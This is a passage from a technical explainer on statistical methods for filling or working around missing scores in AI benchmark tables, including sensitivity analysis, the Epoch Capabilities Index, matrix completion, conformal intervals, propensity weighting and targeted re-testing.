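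$$\hat\mu=\bar y_R+\frac{\lambda+\rho}{\lambda\rho+1}\cdot\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(\bar x-\bar x_R)$$

where $\bar y_R$ is the mean of the measured scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores and the proxy, and $s_y$ and $s_x$ are their standard deviations among measured cases. The sensitivity parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the missingness depends on the score itself relative to the proxy. At $\lambda=0$ it depends only on the proxy, so the scores are MAR. When $\lambda$ is infinite, it depends only on the score. Andridge and Little suggest reporting the results for 0, 1 and infinity.

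Suppose the measured scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the proxy averages 0.4 standard deviations lower among all models than among those with a score.

| Correlation with the proxy | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 35.0 |

The three assumptions give similar answers when the proxy is good, but the answer at $\lambda=\infty$ is unstable when the proxy is weak. In simulations by Andridge and Little with 100 cases, half of them missing, and a correlation of 0.2 between proxy and score, the typical 95% Bayesian interval widened from about 0.6 standard deviations of the measured scores at $\lambda=0$ to as much as 39 at $\lambda=\infty$, which is more than a percentage score can vary. The intervals generally had about the right coverage, but only because the simulations used the correct $\lambda$.

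The method can miss a kind of bias that matters for AI scores. If models with and without a score have the same average proxy, the adjustment is zero for every value of $\lambda$. This happens when developers choose which scores to report based only on the part of the score that other benchmarks can't predict. The analysis would then show no sensitivity, even if the fills were far too high. Andridge and Little acknowledge that similar proxy averages don't rule out bias from unobserved causes. Their method therefore suits gaps that depend on capability, but suspected withholding still needs an explicit shift.

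Later papers replace $\lambda$ with $\phi=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which runs from 0 to 1. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) applies the method to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. It points out that $\phi$ can't be estimated from the data, but that its limited range keeps the analysis bounded.

### Are these parameters arbitrary?

An analyst who leaves out the shift is still choosing a value for it, zero, which the data support no better than 5. The objection that an analyst can get any answer by choosing $\delta$ or $\phi$ therefore applies to leaving out the shift as well. Two leaderboards could fill the same cell under different assumptions and publish contradictory rankings, each without any sign of doubt. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes". A reversal value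 avoids this problem because the analyst can calculate it without choosing a shift, and readers can judge whether it is plausible.

Analysts can also express a parameter as behaviour that readers can assess. Suppose that the published and unpublished scores of equally capable models are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that their means differ by $\delta$. Each extra 6 points on the test then multiplies the odds of publication by $e^{\delta/6}$. This multiplier is 2.3 when $\delta$ is 5, 5.7 when it is 10.4, and 28 when it is 20. Someone who knows how companies prepare release notes could reasonably judge how plausible those figures are.

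Yiadom and Andridge (2024) did the same for $\phi$ in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, using a survey in which 17.7% of people had no score for anxiety and depression. Setting $\phi$ to 1 implied that about half of the people whose true score was 10 out of 12, and three-quarters of those whose true score was 12, hadn't answered all the questions. They considered this unrealistic, and concluded that values above 0.5 often are. Their translation also assumes normal distributions, so it can rule out unrealistic values but can't identify the right one.

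Some judgement therefore remains, and an analyst could still pick a range that preserves a favoured ranking. Fixing the range before looking at the ranking makes that harder. Andridge and Little go further and oppose putting any probability distribution on $\lambda$, because the data contain no information about it and the distribution would determine the answer. That is a good reason to publish separate results for several shifts when there has been no audit. An audit gives the analyst evidence about $\delta$, which makes a single combined interval easier to defend.

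*Nonignorable missing data* cautions against the opposite mistake of testing extreme scenarios for their own sake. It cites a 2010 National Research Council report on clinical trials that would make sensitivity analysis mandatory, but van Buuren prefers a careful imputation to a sensitivity analysis built on implausible assumptions.

### What to publish beside a filled table

Readers can't judge a fill unless they know which cells are imputed and how the analyst chose the values. MIDAS adds a column of ones and zeros that marks the imputed values, and analysts can add the same kind of column to a score matrix. The table below lists what to publish, using Z as the example.

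| Item | What to publish for Z |
|---|---|
| Imputed cells | A mark on the third test, in every copy of the table |
| Reason code | "Unknown", with any evidence found |
| Donors | A, B and C, at distances of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 points, and how often each one supplied the fill |
| Size of the donor pool | $k=3$, with equal chances |
| Number of imputations | 5, with the individual fills |
| Coverage test | The share of hidden scores inside the intervals, the average width, and how the analyst chose which cells to hide |
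| Reversal value | 10.4 points against the rival at 44.0 |
| Observed cells alone | 55.0 on the first two tests, against 53.0 for the rival |

In the last row, Z's 55.0 is far above the rival's three-test average of 44.0 only because Z was not run on the test where the rival scored 26. On the two tests that both models were run on, Z leads by 2 points, compared with 3.5 after imputation. More than half of Z's lead in the filled table comes from its donors' scores.

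## Other ways to handle the gaps

The simplest alternative to imputing Z's third score is to compare Z with its rival only on the two tests run on both. With 200 tasks per test, Z's 2-point lead on those tests has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it is too small to show which model is better. The comparison uses no donor scores, and if its conclusions are limited to those two tests, it needs no assumption about why the third cell is empty. It is evidence about general ability only if the shared tests are representative, and they won't be if a developer left out the tests on which its model did badly.

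Pairwise comparisons may not produce a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on the only test they share, B beats model C on another, and C beats A on a third, each time by 50 to 45. No order of the three models fits all these results. An evaluator who wants a single ranking needs a method that links models through many benchmarks at once.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links models in this way without filling any cells. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it gives each model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score, as a fraction of 1, is

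$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

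Real scores scatter around this curve, and the index models the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The distribution's standard deviation is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's own noise level. The scatter is therefore widest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 100%.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together by Bayesian methods, which produce many plausible sets of values. A model's index is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI scales every set to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no uncertainty and every other model's interval is relative to them. For any two other models, counting how often one is ahead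 across the sets is a better comparison than checking whether their intervals overlap.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores near 0 or 1 give only a rough estimate of capability because the curve relating capability to score is nearly flat there. Models that qualify keep all their scores, but a model with three scores in the middle range and ten above 0.9 is excluded. The rule uses only recorded scores, but it removes models tested mainly on benchmarks that were too hard or too easy for them.

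The likelihood has a term for each observed score and none for the empty cells. The index does not model why cells are empty, so it relies on ignorability, as an ordinary hot deck does. It should handle gaps that depend on capability better than a hot deck, because it estimates each model's capability directly and accounts for the strength of the models tested on each benchmark. Such gaps still violate ignorability in the strict sense, because the pattern of gaps is then evidence about capability that the fit does not use. But Epoch AI's wide, flat priors do not pull a model with few scores towards the average, so the main harm should be lost information.

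Selection on the specific part of a score does as much harm here as it does with donors, and the credible interval would not reveal the error. Suppose again that developers publish only scores above what capability predicts, by 4.8 points on average. If they all do this on one benchmark, the fit makes the benchmark look easier than it is, and its predictions for the unpublished scores are 9.6 points too high. If one developer does it on every benchmark, its models look more capable than they are. Near the middle of the curve, 4.8 points of score correspond to about 2.4 index points at WeirdML's slope and 0.9 at ARC-AGI's.

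An analyst can also fill a cell from the fitted model by drawing one plausible set of parameter values and then a score from the beta distribution. For an AI model with a capability of 150, the curve predicts 72% on ARC-AGI. If $\sigma_b$ were 0.1, the standard deviation would be 9 points, and 95% of draws would lie between about 53% and 88% even if every capability and difficulty were known exactly. The credible interval for the index leaves out this scatter, so it can't serve as an interval for a single score.

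Some of the scatter is systematic. In an earlier version of the model, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the curve predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single capability can't represent these differences, so a filled coding score for a Claude model would probably be too low. Ho and colleagues also thought the model overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. If so, a strong new model's filled scores on those benchmarks would also be too low.

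Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. Each index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the main index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that subject. Epoch AI gets an interval by repeatedly resampling the model's own results, and a model needs only two results to be included. But resampling two results captures, on average, only about half of the variance that their scatter implies, the same small-sample problem that makes the spread of draws from three donors too narrow.

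### Low-rank matrix completion

Matrix completion predicts each empty cell directly. The version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos adopted has four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits, as for matching donors.
2. Standardise each benchmark's column.
3. Fit the observed values with an overall level, an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark and a correction built from two factors.
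4. Reverse the standardisation and the logit to turn the predictions back into scores.

The fitted value in the third step is

$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_m\cdot v_b$$

where $\bar x$, $\bar x_m$ and $\bar x_b$ are the observed averages for the whole table, the model and the benchmark. The vectors $u_m$ and $v_b$ each contain two numbers. To find them, the program starts with random values, holds the benchmark vectors fixed while it fits the model vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty on large values keeps a model with few scores from getting extreme factors.

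The second step sets every column's average to zero, so the overall level and the benchmark offsets are also zero, and the prediction is the model's offset plus the correction. Suppose a model is 0.8 standard deviations above average on the tests it took, its factors are 0.5 and −0.3, and the target benchmark's factors are 0.6 and 0.4. The correction is $0.30-0.12=0.18$, so the prediction is $0.8+0.18=0.98$. If the column's logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the predicted logit is 1.28, or a score of 78%.

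Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the main pattern in the completed table was general capability, which affected all 133 benchmarks in the same direction. The second separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Two factors can therefore represent a model that is unusually good at coding, which a single index cannot.

Selective testing can distort the model offset. If a frontier model has been tested only on hard benchmarks that evaluators ran on other frontier models, its offset will be near zero, like that of a mediocre model tested on popular benchmarks. The two factors then have to account for the difference between these models. Standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell was equally likely to be observed, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table violates this assumption. Synthetic nearest neighbours relaxes the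 assumption, but does not allow for selection on the specific part of a score.

### Intervals and weights for unequal chances

Matrix completion produces one number per cell with no interval, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos added conformal intervals based on past errors. These intervals depend on exchangeability, the condition that every ordering of the past and new errors is equally likely. If 19 past errors and one new error are exchangeable, the new error has a one-in-20 chance of being the largest, so an interval that extends as far as the largest past error will contain the new score 95% of the time. The argument works for any error distribution and any predictor, even a poor one.

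A benchmark with ten scores has too few errors for its own 95% interval, so the analyst has to pool errors from several benchmarks. Making the observed errors exchangeable with the errors in unrun cells is harder. Exchangeability holds when cells are missing completely at random (MCAR), but it may not when they are missing at random (MAR).

Suppose 800 of a table's 1,000 cells for popular models have scores, but only 100 of its 1,000 cells for obscure models do. Prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points for popular models and 12 for obscure ones. An interval of ±9.5 points around each prediction covers 90% of the observed scores but only 64% of the missing ones, because most missing scores belong to obscure models.

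Weighting the past errors can correct this. If $p$ is the probability that a cell was run, each observed error gets a weight of $(1-p)/p$. An error for a popular model then counts as 0.25 and one for an obscure model as 9, so the weighted errors represent the same mix of models as the missing cells. The interval widens to about 18.5 points either way and covers 90% of the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's risk scores partly serve the same purpose, but the errors must still be exchangeable after they are scaled by those scores.

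The estimated probability $p$ is called a propensity. An analyst could get it from a regression that uses the model's release date, price, developer and results on other tests to predict whether each cell has a score.

Propensities can also give a benchmark's mean directly, without imputation. Suppose 15 of 30 frontier models have a score and average 70, while five of 54 other models have one and average 40. The plain mean of the 20 scores is 62.5. Weighting each score by $1/p$ gives 50.7, because each of the five weaker models counts for almost 11 models. A hot deck that drew donors within the same two groups would give the same mean on average. But the unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If scores vary equally within both groups, the 20 scores provide only about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones.

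Like matching, weighting fails when a strict price limit or similar rule gave some cells no chance of being run. It also doesn't correct for withheld results, because the probability of publication then depends on a score the analyst can't see. Finally, weighting gives no value for B's agent score or Z's composite.

### How evaluators filled gaps in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Some of its model pages have shown an estimated index while an independent evaluation was pending. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* details the prompts, weights, numbers of repeats and version history, but is less clear about how the company makes these estimates. Readers can't tell whether an estimate came from a developer's figures, an older version of the index or the scores of similar models, so they can't judge whether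 it is likely to be too high or too low.

These estimates can spread to other tables. Sebastian Raschka openly copies them, as total scores, into his online gallery of AI model designs. The gallery shows "N/A" when Artificial Analysis has published no total for the current version of its index, even if the model had a score under the previous version. Revising an index can therefore create many gaps at once. On November 2, 2026, shortly after version 5.0 changed several of the index's tests, only 15 of the 87 models with a matching page had a new total.

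If a model lacks only one of the nine tests, a simple range is more informative than an unexplained estimate. A 10-point error in a filled score moves the index by 1.5 points for FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%, and by 0.5 points for GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents with a weight of 5%. Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index that compares models released years apart. It uses item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that includes Epoch AI's curve.

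*Coresets Before Score Sets*, published in July 2026, filled in the missing 4.29% of its model-question results once, using a neural network trained on the observed results. The network learns a general level for each model and question, plus numbers describing how they interact. It had learned nothing about the models reserved for testing, so the researchers filled those models' gaps with each model's own average. This assumes the missing questions were as hard for the model as the ones it answered.

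With so few gaps, filling each gap once does little harm to the overall average. If the filled values were 10 points too high, the average across all models and questions would rise by 0.43 points. But if two of the 18 models had all the gaps, 39% of their results would be filled in, and the same error would raise their averages by almost 4 points.

In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) wanted a small set of tasks that would predict the overall pass rate of a configuration of Microsoft's Excel Agent (a model with its prompts and tools). They had records of which spreadsheet tasks different configurations had passed, and they filled each missing result with the task's average. They chose this simpler method over nearest neighbours or matrix completion, which they argue would feed a second model's errors into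 their regression and leak information between tasks. They say a task's average can dilute real differences but can't create a signal, because it is the same for every configuration that skipped the task.

This is true when two configurations skipped the same task, but not when only one of them did. Suppose one configuration passes 80% of tasks and another 70%, while the average is 50%. If the stronger one skipped half the tasks, filling them with averages lowers its score to 65%, below the weaker one's 70%. Ranking models by their filled rows can therefore reverse their order. Vasilescu and colleagues avoid this because they calculate overall pass rates from observed results and use the fills only as inputs to their regression.

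In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's hold-out test, the typical error of column means was nearly twice that of averaging similar models. Filling gaps with the mean also reduces a column's spread, which weakens its correlations with other benchmarks. In a column with 20 scores and 64 gaps, the standard deviation falls by roughly half. Vasilescu and colleagues acknowledge that mean fills weaken the coefficients of columns with many gaps and may be inappropriate given why the scores are missing.

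To check whether the fills had affected their results, they repeated the analysis on a complete block of 99 runs and 715 tasks. Their main finding held. When several tasks were almost equally good predictors, choosing the one that added the most variety improved predictions for new runs. This is good evidence that imputation did not cause the finding, although the 99 runs covered only 46 distinct configurations. They did not compare column means with learned fills, so this is not evidence that column means are better.

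### Running some of the missing tests

Running the missing test gives a measured score, so there is no need for assumptions to fill the cell, and it need not be expensive. Vasilescu and colleagues estimated that running their full benchmark on a new frontier model took four hours and about $1,000 in tokens. If a company's choice of which model to buy depends on one cell, running the test may cost less than a long debate over the statistics.

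Answers to a few well-chosen questions can also be used to predict a model's scores on tasks it hasn't run. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly treated ten models as new and used the other 55 to learn about the questions. Their method then chose each question by how much its answer was expected to reduce uncertainty about the new model's scores on other tasks. After only 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 points. Accounting for each question's expected cost reduced the tokens needed for that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

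The method chose which questions to ask using only answers already recorded, so the cause of the new model's remaining gaps is known, and they are MAR by design. However, the earlier models must have answered every question, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. The method also predicts a task's score from answers to other tasks, so it can miss a weakness specific to that task. To find one, the evaluator has to ask some questions from the task itself.

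### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes about the gaps | Interval | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks only | Nothing, for those benchmarks | Test noise | Comparing two models |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Ignorable, with one main ability | 90% credible interval for capability | One overall scale |
| Matrix completion with conformal intervals | Observed and missing errors are exchangeable, after any weighting | Interval for a score | One cell |
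| Propensity weighting | MAR given recorded facts, and every cell had a chance of being run | Interval for a mean | A benchmark's mean |
| Column-mean fill | MCAR, for an unbiased mean | None of its own | A placeholder when gaps are few |
| Multiply imputed hot deck | MAR given the matching variables, with close donors | Combined interval from several tables | Several analyses of one table |
| Running the test | Nothing, if the evaluator reports every result | Test noise | A cell that decides the conclusion |

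A hot deck is better when an analyst needs a complete table of realistic scores for several later analyses. Suppose a benchmark's true scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, so that 9% of models score above 60. If a method's predictions capture 64% of the variance, they have a standard deviation of 12 and only 5% of them exceed 60, so a count of strong models based on the predictions would be too low. Hot-deck draws keep the variation that the predictions lose. When one donor supplies several cells, the draws also keep that donor's combination of strengths and weaknesses.

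An analyst could combine matrix completion with hot-deck imputation by using the completion to predict the target score for every model, then drawing donors from the measured models with similar predictions. This is predictive mean matching with a better predictor. To keep the draws proper, the analyst should refit the completion on resampled data for each filled table.

When a cell has only three or four plausible donors, conformal intervals are a better choice than a hot deck because they can use information about errors from other columns. For a new frontier model, every donor may be weaker. A fitted curve or two-factor model can predict a score above any yet observed, which a hot deck cannot do. That prediction is an extrapolation, so a few real test results are more useful.

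A hot deck is also unnecessary when the only goal is a single index. Epoch AI's method estimates one from the observed scores, with an interval, without filling in the missing cells. If the index is a fixed weighted average, as at Artificial Analysis, the evaluator can run the missing tests with the largest weights first and report a range for the rest.
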